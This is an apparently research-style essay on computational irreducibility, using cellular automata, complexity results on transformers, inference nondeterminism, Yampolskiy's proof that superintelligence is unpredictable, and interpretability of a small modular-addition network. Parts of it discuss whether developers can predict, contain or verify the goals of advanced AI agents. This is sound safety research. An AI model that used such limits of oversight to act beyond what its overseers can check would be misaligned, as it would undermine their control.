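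Rule 30 has the rule table 00011110. Starting from a single 1 in an endless row of 0s, it produces 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The left side of the resulting triangle soon settles into stripes, but the right side never does. The column of cells below the original 1 passes the standard tests of randomness, and for many years Mathematica used rule 30 to generate random whole numbers, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*. Row n is 2n + 1 cells wide, so running the rule to row n takes about n^2 cell updates, or about a trillion for row one million.

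Rule 90 starts from the same single 1 and sets a cell to 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. It draws an intricate pattern of nested triangles, but anyone can work out a later row without computing the rows before it. Row 1,024, for example, contains exactly two 1s, each 1,024 places from the centre, and row n follows the same pattern whenever n is a power of two. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) points out that a program can write down any row n of rule 90 in a time proportional to n instead of n^2.

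Nobody has found such a shortcut for rule 30 or proved that there is none. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered $10,000 for an answer to each of three questions about the rule's central column, which had occupied him for more than 35 years. According to Silicon UK, the questions are whether the column ever starts repeating, whether 0 and 1 are equally common in it on average, and whether finding its nth cell always takes an effort at least proportional to n. A yes to the third would fall well short of proving full irreducibility. Running the rule takes about n^2 updates, so a method that took n^1.5 would still be possible and would be a large saving. If the column did repeat, one could find its billionth cell by long division, but *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* reports that even the first question is unsolved.

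### What would count as a proof

Zwirn and Delahaye rejected two definitions of an irreducible process. The first says that nobody can reach the process's nth state without passing through all the earlier states, which they found too strict. A program could run rule 30 with every 0 and 1 swapped, then swap them back at the end. It would never produce any of the earlier rows, but it would not be a shortcut. The second defines irreducibility by speed alone, and they rejected it because some unrelated method might happen to be just as slow.

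Their definition allows for such disguises. Let T(n) be the time that the fastest step-by-step simulation needs to reach row n. An automaton is irreducible if every program that can compute row n, for any n, produces intermediate results r1, r2, r3, ... that a single decoding program can turn into the corresponding rows. Decoding each row must take much less time than T(n)/n, the simulation's average time per row.

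From this, Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can be faster than the simulation by more than a constant factor. Any program M that computes the rows can be changed to pause at each intermediate result, decode it and write out the row. The n pauses are each much shorter than T(n)/n, so together they add much less than T(n). The altered program writes out every row in order, which makes it a step-by-step simulation, so it cannot be faster than the fastest one. The original M takes almost the same time, so it cannot be much faster either.

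The proof applies to any process that meets the definition, but Zwirn and Delahaye could not show that any particular process does. They left this as an open problem, with rule 30, rule 110 and the sequence of prime numbers among the candidates. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, improved the definition and proposed new candidates, again without a proof. One of the original candidates, the powers of 2 in decimal notation, looks like a poor one, because a program can get 2^100 by squaring 2^50 without computing the powers in between. Zwirn's later paper describes the same shortcut for powers of 3. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, say it is unclear how many functions satisfy the definition.

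Sornette and Osorio (2010) are less careful. In *Prediction*, they state that the data from most dynamical systems "have been proved to be computationally irreducible", citing a theorem that most strings of data have no description much shorter than themselves. That theorem is about the length of a description, not the time it takes to carry out. For example, row one million of rule 30 has a very short description (the rule and the number one million), however long it takes to compute.

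No method can always predict any program's output in less time than the program takes to run, a proved limit that Krumm and Müller attribute to the physicist Seth Lloyd. The proof adds a time limit to Turing's argument and, like that argument, does not rule out a faster method for one particular program. Rule 90, for example, is a program whose output is easy to predict in less time than it takes to run.

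All these results concern processes that can go on without limit. Zwirn and Delahaye note that the fastest program for any single finite result is the one that simply prints it. Strictly speaking, then, a language model that takes in a limited number of tokens falls outside the definition. We can still ask whether the work of predicting it grows about as fast as the work of running it as chains of thought and agent loops get longer.

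### From automata to AI

Peter Park argued in 2022 that advanced AI is irreducible. He thinks brains and evolving organisms are the best comparison for large neural networks. The ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues had argued that ecosystems are often irreducible because nobody can list in advance which features of an organism's surroundings will matter to it, species interact in complicated ways, and their interactions can create entirely new situations. Park thinks all three reasons apply to an advanced AI acting in the world. If so, the most efficient way to learn what it will do in an environment is to run it in exactly that environment. Park concludes that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's procedure from its weights and activity, is unlikely to improve much on trial and error.

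Each step in this argument is a judgement about what is plausible, and Park presents it that way. Nobody has proved that ecosystems are irreducible in Zwirn and Delahaye's sense, let alone that AI systems are irreducible because they resemble ecosystems. Park also accepts that researchers might understand a network in fine detail with enough time and computing power, but objects that they may not have enough of either.

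Park cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up, as a warning, and says it failed because of irreducibility. This is a strange example, because if brains were irreducible, simulation would be the only way to predict them. Critics at the time complained that the project was premature and had sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour, which suggests that it failed for lack of knowledge instead. A network's owner can also read every weight and record every activation, which nobody can do with a brain. Park replies that better access may speed things up moderately but doesn't remove the core problem, which is true if that problem exists.

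He also thinks irreducibility is probably an inevitable result of deep learning, unlike software that an engineer designs. But Rule 30, the leading candidate for irreducibility, has only eight entries and can be written by hand. If the lack of a known shortcut makes a system unpredictable, hand-written programs can be just as unpredictable as learned ones.

Wolfram himself makes a better case for a link with learning in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, an essay from August 2024. He trains systems so simple that one can see everything they do. One of them is a grid in which each position applies either rule 4 or rule 146. The goal is a pattern that starts from a single cell and dies out after exactly 50 steps. Training changes one randomly chosen position at a time and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse. It succeeds easily, but most of its solutions look like complicated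 accidents. A person could solve the problem by putting rule 146 in one well-chosen place, but training normally misses that solution.

Wolfram concludes that training picks out ready-made pieces of complicated computation that happen to do the job, much as someone might build a wall from whatever stones are lying around, rather than building mechanisms as an engineer would. He expects most of these pieces to be irreducible, so he thinks there will be no general explanation of how a trained system works. He also thinks that keeping a system reducible, so that people can know in advance what it will do, means giving up some of its power.

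Wolfram's experiments show that training on a goal need not produce a tidy solution even when one exists, which sets learned logic apart from most engineering. But he does not prove that any of his trained systems lacks a shortcut, and a solution that looks complicated in a picture may still have one, as Rule 90 does. The trade-off also isn't specific to learning, since it would apply equally to a handwritten program designed to make full use of a computer's power. Wolfram also allows for what he calls a "loophole", because every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility where simple laws hold. He accepts that neural networks have such pockets but doubts that they will concern things people care about.

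### How much of a network's work is sequential?

Complexity theory has more definite results about one kind of shortcut, doing many steps at the same time. Adding a million numbers one after another takes 999,999 steps. With enough processors, one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in 20 rounds with the same total number of additions. Some computations seem impossible to speed up this way because each step needs the result of the one before.

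A single forward pass contains no long chain of dependent steps for an observer to skip. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, calculating with a realistic number of digits, can compute only what a certain family of very shallow circuits can also compute. The units in these circuits count their inputs and compare the count with a threshold, and the number of layers stays the same however long the input gets. If standard conjectures are right, a forward pass also cannot solve problems that require a long chain of dependent steps, such as tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles and saying where each one ends up.

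A chain of thought removes this limit, because the model can write down the position of the cups after each shuffle and read it back on the next pass. In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the cups. And if it may grow like any fixed power of the length, such models can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems with reasonably fast methods. (These are results about what some setting of the weights can do. Training may not find that setting.)

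In the *circuit value problem*, the task is to predict the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates from the circuit and its inputs. Working through the gates in order always solves it. The problem is also *P-complete*, which means that a method for solving it in very few parallel rounds would give such a method for every problem in P. "Very few" means that the number of rounds grows only like some power of the logarithm of the problem's size, with a reasonable number of processors. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, and the conjecture that it doesn't is written P ≠ NC.

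The same difficulty applies to neural networks. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(x + y − 1) is an AND gate and 1 − x is a NOT gate, and these two are enough to build any circuit. A deep enough network can therefore copy a circuit gate by gate, and so can a model with a long enough chain of thought. A method that could always find the end of such a chain in a few parallel rounds could also solve the circuit value problem that quickly. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110, one of Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates, is also P-complete.

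This result is the best reason to think that long reasoning has no large shortcut, but it has three limits. It depends on P ≠ NC, which nobody has proved. It is a worst-case result, so a model's actual chains of thought could still be easy to predict. And it applies to hand-designed circuits as much as to learned ones.

Modest shortcuts exist. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens of a large one, and the large model then checks all the predictions in a single pass. Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google reported in 2022 that this made a large model two to three times faster without changing the distribution of its outputs. The speed-up depends on the small model being right much of the time. The large model still has to run, because nobody knows beforehand which predictions are wrong, but much of its output can evidently be predicted with far less computation.

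### Predicting less than everything

Irreducibility concerns exact prediction, but people often want a less detailed one. A cubic metre of air contains more than 10^25 molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet, as Sornette and Osorio point out, a one-line formula gives the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas. This is coarse-grained prediction, and two physicists found a way to test it on Wolfram's automata.

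In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row of cells into blocks and summarised each block by a single symbol. They then looked for a second, coarser automaton that could run on the summaries alone. Running the detailed automaton for several steps and then summarising the result had to give exactly the same row as summarising the starting row and running the coarse automaton for one step. This had to hold for every possible starting row.

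They did this with rule 146, one of the two rules in Wolfram's grid. It gives a 1 for the combinations 111, 100 and 001, and a 0 for the other five. Its behaviour looks random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and wrote 1 for a block if all its cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. The blocks follow rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1. One step of rule 128 corresponds to three steps of rule 146.

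To check this by hand, we can work out what the five cells above three neighbouring cells must have been if all three are 1 after a step of rule 146. Read from left to right, the five cells form three overlapping combinations, each of which must be 111, 100 or 001.

- If the first is 001, the second begins with 01, and no permitted combination does.
- If the first is 100, the second must be 001, and then the third begins with 01, which is again impossible.
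- If the first is 111, the second and third must also be 111.

So three 1s in a row can come only from five. By the same reasoning, five can come only from seven, and seven only from nine. After three steps, a block is full if and only if it and the blocks on both sides of it were full at the start, which is what rule 128 requires.

The result is a shortcut because we can use it to predict some of rule 146's behavior without running it. If a row contains a stretch of 1,000 full blocks between blocks that are not full, the stretch loses one block at each end every three steps. It will be gone after 1,500 steps, whatever the rest of the row is doing, and no new full blocks will ever form. But the prediction is not very informative, because full blocks are rare in a random row and soon disappear. After that, the coarse automaton contains only 0s, while the individual cells of rule 146 still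 look random.

A system can be hard to predict in detail and still permit proofs about what it will never do. Israeli and Goldenfeld found ways to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110, which is Turing-complete and which they describe as proven irreducible. They use the word more loosely than Zwirn and Delahaye do. Turing-completeness makes some questions about a rule's long-term behaviour undecidable, but it does not by itself show that every program predicting the rule has to retrace its steps. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so if one writes 1 for a block of five cells with this sequence and 0 for any other block, every block becomes 0 and stays 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld call these dynamics trivial, but they guarantee that the sequence will not occur at any later time, whatever the starting row.

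The figure of 240 includes many such trivial cases, and some in which the coarse description drops very little. With blocks of six cells, for example, rule 110 has 64 possible blocks, and the coarse version still needs 63 symbols. Rule 184 is a more useful case. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld treat it as a model of traffic on a single-lane road, where a 1 is a car that moves one place to the right if that place is free. They sort pairs of cells into empty, half full and full, and the coarse automaton follows the traffic jams without tracking individual cars.

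Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse-graining for 16 rules, which are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, their mirror images, and the versions with 0 and 1 exchanged. They suspected that they merely lacked computing power, because the number of possible summaries grows very quickly with block size, reaching about 3.4 × 10^38 for blocks of seven cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons a summary as soon as it leads to a contradiction. This let them check, on a laptop, all blocks of up to seven cells whose summaries follow another elementary rule. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but none for the 16 rules. Whether these rules have any coarse description remains open, so this reply to Wolfram has not yet been shown to work for his favourite example, rule 30.

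Park accepts coarse-grained prediction and even recommends it, because he thinks only simple models with sound first principles will hold up in new circumstances. His best example is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters. Whichever sex is rarer has more offspring on average, so parents who produce more of it do better. For AI, he suggests game-theoretic models and safety plans that restrict the actions a system can take. He warns that such predictions are few and narrow.

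The source of the coarse description remains in dispute. Park treats coarse models as an alternative to studying a network's internal data, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found their coarse automata by working through the detailed rules, and the proof for rule 146 uses only the rule's table of eight results. Interpretability researchers hope for something similar in networks, a description in terms of features and circuits that leaves out most of the individual weights and still predicts what the network will do. Irreducibility doesn't rule this out, but researchers have to look inside actual networks to learn whether it will work. The automata don't show that it will, because rule 146 is one short rule applied everywhere, while a language model has billions of different weights.

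### Does a copy give the same answer?

If Park is right that the only way to know what a network will do is to run it, anyone who has the weights can still run a copy first and see what it does. This works only if the copy and the original behave alike, and in practice they often do not.

Sampling is the obvious reason, since the software draws each token at random. How random the draw is depends on a setting called the *temperature*. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. A token that scores 1 point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn at temperature 1, and about 7.4 times as likely at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so one would expect the same question to get the same answer every time.

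It often doesn't, because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, and many language models use a 16-bit format with only eight binary digits of precision. In this format the next number after 256 is 258. If a computer adds 1 to 256, it rounds the result back to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But if it adds the two 1s first and then adds their sum to 256, it gets 258, so the order of addition changes the result. Chips usually keep extra digits while they add, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

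The order of addition can vary from one run to the next because of *batching*. A company that runs a model processes many users' requests together to use its chips efficiently, and the software chooses how to split up the long sums based on the size of the batch. The last digits of a customer's scores can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. This usually doesn't change the text. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too, because every later token depends on the earlier ones.

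Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured the effect in 2025. They gave the language model Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which occurred 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and the other eight gave it as New York City.

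The consequences can be larger when a model reasons at length. Jiayi Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested a model with seven billion weights that writes long chains of thought before answering. They always took the most probable token and changed only the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. The model's accuracy varied by up to 9 percent and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Someone who tests a copy on different hardware may therefore see it reach a different conclusion.

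This variation is predictable in principle, however, and engineers can remove it. Horace He and colleagues rewrote the parts of the software that add up numbers so that they always use the same order, whatever the size of the batch. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a test with a smaller model, the change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating with 32 bits instead of 16 removes nearly all the variation, and that the weights can still be stored in 16 bits to save memory. If the copy uses the same seed, it will also make the same random choices when sampling. Rounding has nothing to do with the logic a network learns, and programmers who write weather simulations have to deal with it too.

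### Copying the model without its surroundings

An exact copy of a model gives the same output only if it receives the same input. This is easy to arrange for a single question, but for an agent that works on its own for a week, somebody would have to give the copy every web page, email and error message that the original will receive.

Krumm and Müller describe what this would take for a human being. They imagine a cook, John Smith, who chooses his breakfast each morning from thousands of dishes. In the evening, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain, and simulate everything in it overnight to find out what he will cook. Krumm and Müller make the task easier by assuming that physics is deterministic and that Smith stays at home until morning. They need the second assumption because the scan would miss outside influences on his choice. If a friend phoned at midnight and mentioned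 pancakes, the scientists would have needed to scan the friend as well, and whoever the friend had talked to that day.

If an agent answers emails, its developers can find out what it would reply to any message they think of by giving that message to a copy, but they cannot tell which messages will arrive. Even a short exchange could go in too many ways to try them all. If a correspondent might respond in ten different ways at each of 20 turns, there are 10^20 possible conversations.

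Running the copy in the real world before the original doesn't solve the problem, because the copy's actions change the conditions the original will face. If the copy sends an email, the recipient will answer the original differently the next day. Two copies of a trading program compete for the same shares and move the price.

Developers can repeat an agent's past run if they have saved everything the agent received. They feed the saved pages and messages to a copy, which then does the same thing again. This helps them investigate an accident, but it stops working as soon as they change something. If the altered agent searches for a different phrase, the record contains no results for it, and the developers have to invent some or go back to the live web, which has changed since.

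Developers can also make an agent's surroundings small enough to copy. An agent that works on a fixed folder of files, with no internet connection and nobody to talk to, receives only inputs that its developers already have. As long as it stays in that environment, a copy with the same software, the same random seed and the same fixed order of addition will do exactly what the original does.

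## Can people predict a system more intelligent than they are?

Someone who is bad at chess can still find out a chess program's next move by running a copy of the program on a laptop. Yampolskiy nevertheless offers a proof that people cannot predict a system more intelligent than they are.

### Yampolskiy's proof

*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the website Arbital, states that people usually can't predict exactly what an agent smarter than they are will do, because if they could, they would be that smart themselves. This rule, called *Vinge's Principle*, has its roots in fiction. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer, never wrote the story he had in mind about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author would have to be as clever as the character to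 work out everything the character would think of.

In 2019 Yampolskiy turned this into a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of what it sets out to prove and derives an absurdity:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person. So the supposition is false.

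Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. In his later paper on controllability, he quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms, and the other only means "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy aims for a proof, so each step of his argument has to follow from the one before.

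### Time, tools and copies

Anyone who can predict Deep Blue's moves can play chess as well as it does, but only if they finish each prediction while it is still their turn. *Deep Blue* (2001), by the machine's builders Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, reports that it examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches during the 1997 match. That is about 23 billion positions in three minutes. A person who worked through the same calculation on paper, at one position per minute, would need about 43,000 years for a single move. They would lose on time long before they finished, so being able to predict Deep Blue this way would not make them a great chess player.

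Using a copy of the program to predict it removes the delay but undermines the third step, because a person can make the program's decisions without having its ability, as a cheat does by consulting a chess program on a phone. The cheat and the phone together are as strong as the program, but counting them together makes the fourth step fail, because a superintelligence is defined as smarter than any person, not as smarter than a person who has a copy of it. Neither case leads to a contradiction, so the proof covers only people who predict with their own heads in the time available.

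That still matters in practice because a copy of a superintelligence is also a superintelligence. Developers who fear what the original might do have reason to fear the copy too.

People can also predict what someone will do without matching that person's reasoning. The husband of a Nobel laureate in physics may know what she will order in a restaurant, even if he doesn't understand her physics, because he has seen her order it for years.

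Predicting a system can also mean predicting all of its decisions or only most of them. Someone who cannot predict all of them will get at least one wrong, but may still get most of them right. Suppose an amateur correctly guesses 95 percent of a champion's moves, which is more plausible than it sounds because many moves are forced or obvious. In a 40-move game, the amateur would guess two moves wrong, and playing those moves instead of the champion's could be enough to lose. The amateur can therefore predict the champion well and still be a much weaker player. But the misses are likely to be moves where the champion saw something the amateur did not, and those are the moves most worth predicting.

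Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance and claims only that its accuracy is limited, especially for a superintelligence in unfamiliar territory. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. This can't hold in general. A child who has learned to play noughts and crosses perfectly can predict that a superintelligence trying not to lose will block every threatened row and that the game will end in a draw. Despite the enormous gap in intelligence, the child can't predict only which of several equally good squares the machine will pick. *Vingean uncertainty* allows for such cases, noting that the principle may break down in a very simple, closed domain. The rule can also fail in the other direction. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that an AI less competent than people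 might still be hard to predict if it searches among possibilities that people find difficult to handle.

A weaker version of the proof holds. People who rely on their own thinking, in the time allowed, cannot foresee every choice of someone who is better at a task because of those choices. This is nearly true by definition. For example, a club player facing Kasparov cannot foresee all of his moves. The argument doesn't apply to Laplace's demon, so it limits human predictors rather than prediction in general.

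### Unpredictable moves, predictable results

In a 1990s mailing-list debate, one participant anticipated Yampolskiy's argument, writing that a posthuman whose actions people could predict would be "no different from a wind-up toy". The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Re: The Singularity* that there is a "vast region of predictability" between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Chess provides some examples of this partial predictability.

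In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a chess game between Kasparov and "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. He believes Kasparov is the better player, but he is too weak a player himself to tell their styles apart. To predict either man's next move, he can only choose the best move he can find, so his guess is the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better therefore doesn't help him predict any single move, but it does lead him to predict that Kasparov will win.

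*Vingean uncertainty* is this combination of less confidence about an agent's actions and more confidence about their result. The Arbital article illustrates it with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer writes down a probability for every legal move. An imaginary second player, RandomBlue, picks each move at random, using the probabilities the observer would give Deep Blue's moves in the same position. In any given position, the observer has the same expectations about both players' next move, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

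Suppose, for illustration, that in every position the observer assigns a total probability of 10 percent to blunders that look as good as the other moves. RandomBlue will get through 40 moves without a blunder only about 1.5 percent of the time (0.9^40). Deep Blue can recognise most of the blunders and avoids them. The 10 percent is RandomBlue's real chance of blundering on each move, but for Deep Blue it only reflects what the observer doesn't know. An observer with unlimited computing power could work out Deep Blue's moves and would no longer give the two players the same probabilities.

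If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad, the observer should suspect that it is better than it looks, whereas a bad-looking move from RandomBlue is probably just bad. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* similarly pointed out that, against an opponent who moves at random, one becomes more confident of winning as the moves become more surprising. So an observer can't infer the likely result from the unpredictability of a player's moves without also knowing how competent the player is.

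*Belief in Intelligence* also gives an everyday example. A friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport in a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is sure they will arrive. One reader objected that this is unremarkable because a thermostat does the same. If it is set to 20°C, one can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are inside. The reader is right that outcomes can be predictable wherever a system keeps adjusting towards a target, and that this takes no great intelligence. But the thermostat differs from chess because its owner lacks information about the weather, while a chess player can see the whole board and lacks only the ability to calculate far enough.

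### Deep Blue's handwritten logic

People designed Deep Blue's logic. Campbell and colleagues describe a search program, written in C, that passed positions to 480 custom chips. To choose a move, the machine searched through its possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. In three minutes it looked about 12 single moves ahead on average, and further where one side could force the other's replies. It scored the positions it reached using more than 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, then worked backwards from the scores, assuming each side would choose its best move. After an earlier version lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, the team spent most of its time redesigning and tuning the scoring, partly to correct faults noticed in those games. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch 3.5–2.5.

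Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted its every move if they had entered one by hand for each possible position, but *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky, gives two reasons why this would not have worked. There are far too many positions, and even a complete table would have contained only the moves that the programmers themselves thought best. They were not world champions, so the table would not have beaten Kasparov.

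Another of Yampolskiy's examples is AlphaZero, which learned its own logic. A weaker player cannot foresee either program's moves because the programs play better, and this would still be true if every line of AlphaZero's logic were explained.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow from the proof, because people can guarantee something about a system's behavior without predicting its particular actions. Deep Blue's makers couldn't predict its next move, but they could design it never to move a bishop like a knight. Yudkowsky observes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, yet knows that it won't reach out and overturn the board. Such guarantees are harder to give when a system has more ways to act, as an agent with an internet connection and a bank account does.

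### When nobody knows the goal

Yudkowsky can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows that Kasparov wants to win. Yudkowsky can predict that he will reach the airport because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight. If the friend secretly wanted him to miss it, the friend's planning skill and knowledge of the city would make him less likely to get there.

Some writers think people could still predict a good deal about a superintelligence. Yampolskiy quotes replies by Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen to Vinge, who had called the future after superhuman intelligence "unknowable". (Vinge apparently didn't mean this literally. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, gives his more careful phrase as "qualitatively less understandable".) Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.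 If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that a superintelligence's creators could influence its values, so people might predict what it would do with the world by working out which values its creators would give it. Nielsen called it "ridiculous" to say that no useful predictions were possible, since one can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid.

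Nielsen's exclusions are the safest of these predictions because they hold regardless of the system's goals, but they rule out very little. For example, knowing that an AI agent cannot send money faster than light does not help a bank that uses one. Bostrom's prediction about space assumes that a superintelligence would have a use for that much space and matter, which is plausible for many goals but not for all. His argument about values assumes that the creators succeed in giving the machine the values they intend.

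Learned logic makes a difference to this last assumption. The rules of chess define a win, and Deep Blue's makers programmed its search and scoring to pursue one. The developers of a trained network choose what training will reward, but no line of code specifies what the finished network will pursue. Even the intended goal may be vague, as in Yampolskiy's example, "make the world better." AlphaZero causes less worry because every chess game has a clear result, and anyone can check over thousands of games that the program tries to win. Most of what a general-purpose agent does has no such result to check. A stronger player's moves are unpredictable with or without learned logic, but learned logic can keep people from knowing the goal, which would have let them predict the result anyway.

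People can still make some inferences without that knowledge. *Vingean uncertainty* suggests that people who found a well-designed alien machine could guess that its superconducting cables carried power efficiently from one place to another, even if they had no idea what the power was for. This guess relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that many different goals call for the same means. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know where a driver is going can expect a stop for fuel on a long trip. Yampolskiy goes further, asserting without proof that all sufficiently intelligent agents will adopt the same instrumental goals. Even if he is right, people still wouldn't know an agent's ultimate goal.

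Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the builder of a general-purpose AI to an engineer who promises that a new aeroplane is very safe but has no idea how it will fly. They think such a promise could be justified, but only by verifying the system's goal, because nobody can check its behaviour in every situation it might meet. People could verify Deep Blue's goal by reading its hand-written search program and scoring function, but they would have to find a trained network's goal in its weights or infer it from the network's behaviour.

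## Does working out a small network's logic make its behaviour predictable?

Nobody can yet read much from a large network's weights, including its goals, but researchers have worked out the learned logic of some very small networks almost completely. The best-known of these adds numbers the way a clock does. Three hours after eleven o'clock is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, which means adding the numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

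### How the network adds

To an untrained network, "5" is only a label, and nothing about it shows that it comes after 4. Training gives each number an angle. The angle for a number a is w × a, where w is k/113 of a full turn and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores each angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle.

It then adds the two angles by means of two identities from school trigonometry:

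cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so this last step is a weighted sum. A cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. That happens when a + b − c is zero or a multiple of 113, meaning c is the right answer.

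Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1. With k = 1, each number is one seventh of a turn (51.4°) further round than the one before. So 3 becomes 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 5 becomes 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.22, −0.97). Putting these into the first two identities gives 0.62 and 0.78, the coordinates of the angle 51.4°, which belongs to the number 1. The scores are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
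|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

With 113 numbers on the circle instead of seven, the runner-up would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, so a tiny error could put it first. The trained network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

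### Testing the explanation

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's computation. If it is right, removing any of the five frequencies from the scores should hurt performance, and removing everything else should not. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else cut the loss by 70 percent, so the other components had been doing slight harm. The researchers also replaced 433 of the network's 512 ReLU units with formulas made of sines and cosines, and its accuracy stayed the same. When they removed the ten patterns of activity that carry the answer (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the roughly 4.7 expected from random guessing.

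A sum of five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the other 5 percent is unexplained.

Anyone who knows that this network adds correctly can predict its answers by doing the addition themselves, without trigonometry, and a computer can check all 12,769 questions in a moment. The explanation helps with questions that can't be answered by running the finished network, such as what it will do after somebody alters it, or what happened during training.

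For thousands of rounds of training, the network answered its training questions correctly and nearly all the others wrongly, because it had memorised the answers. Then, around round 10,000, its accuracy on the other questions rose abruptly to almost 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how well those frequencies alone performed in earlier versions. Their performance started to improve during a phase from round 1,400 to round 9,400, while the ordinary test results stayed flat, so the new method was in place before the jump. The jump came when *weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights, led the network to lose the memorised answers. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

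This is a good explanation after the fact but only a partial forecast. The measure requires knowing the final frequencies, which come from examining the trained network, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance when the jump will come. Their account has since led to a forecast, however. If memorising causes the delay, a network with less room to memorise should learn sooner. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tests this with two design changes, one restricting the geometry of the network's internal values and the other forcing it to treat a + b and b + a alike. It reports faster learning.

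### A second way to add

Networks trained on this task don't all learn the same method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some use the method above, which they call the Clock, while others use one they call the Pizza.

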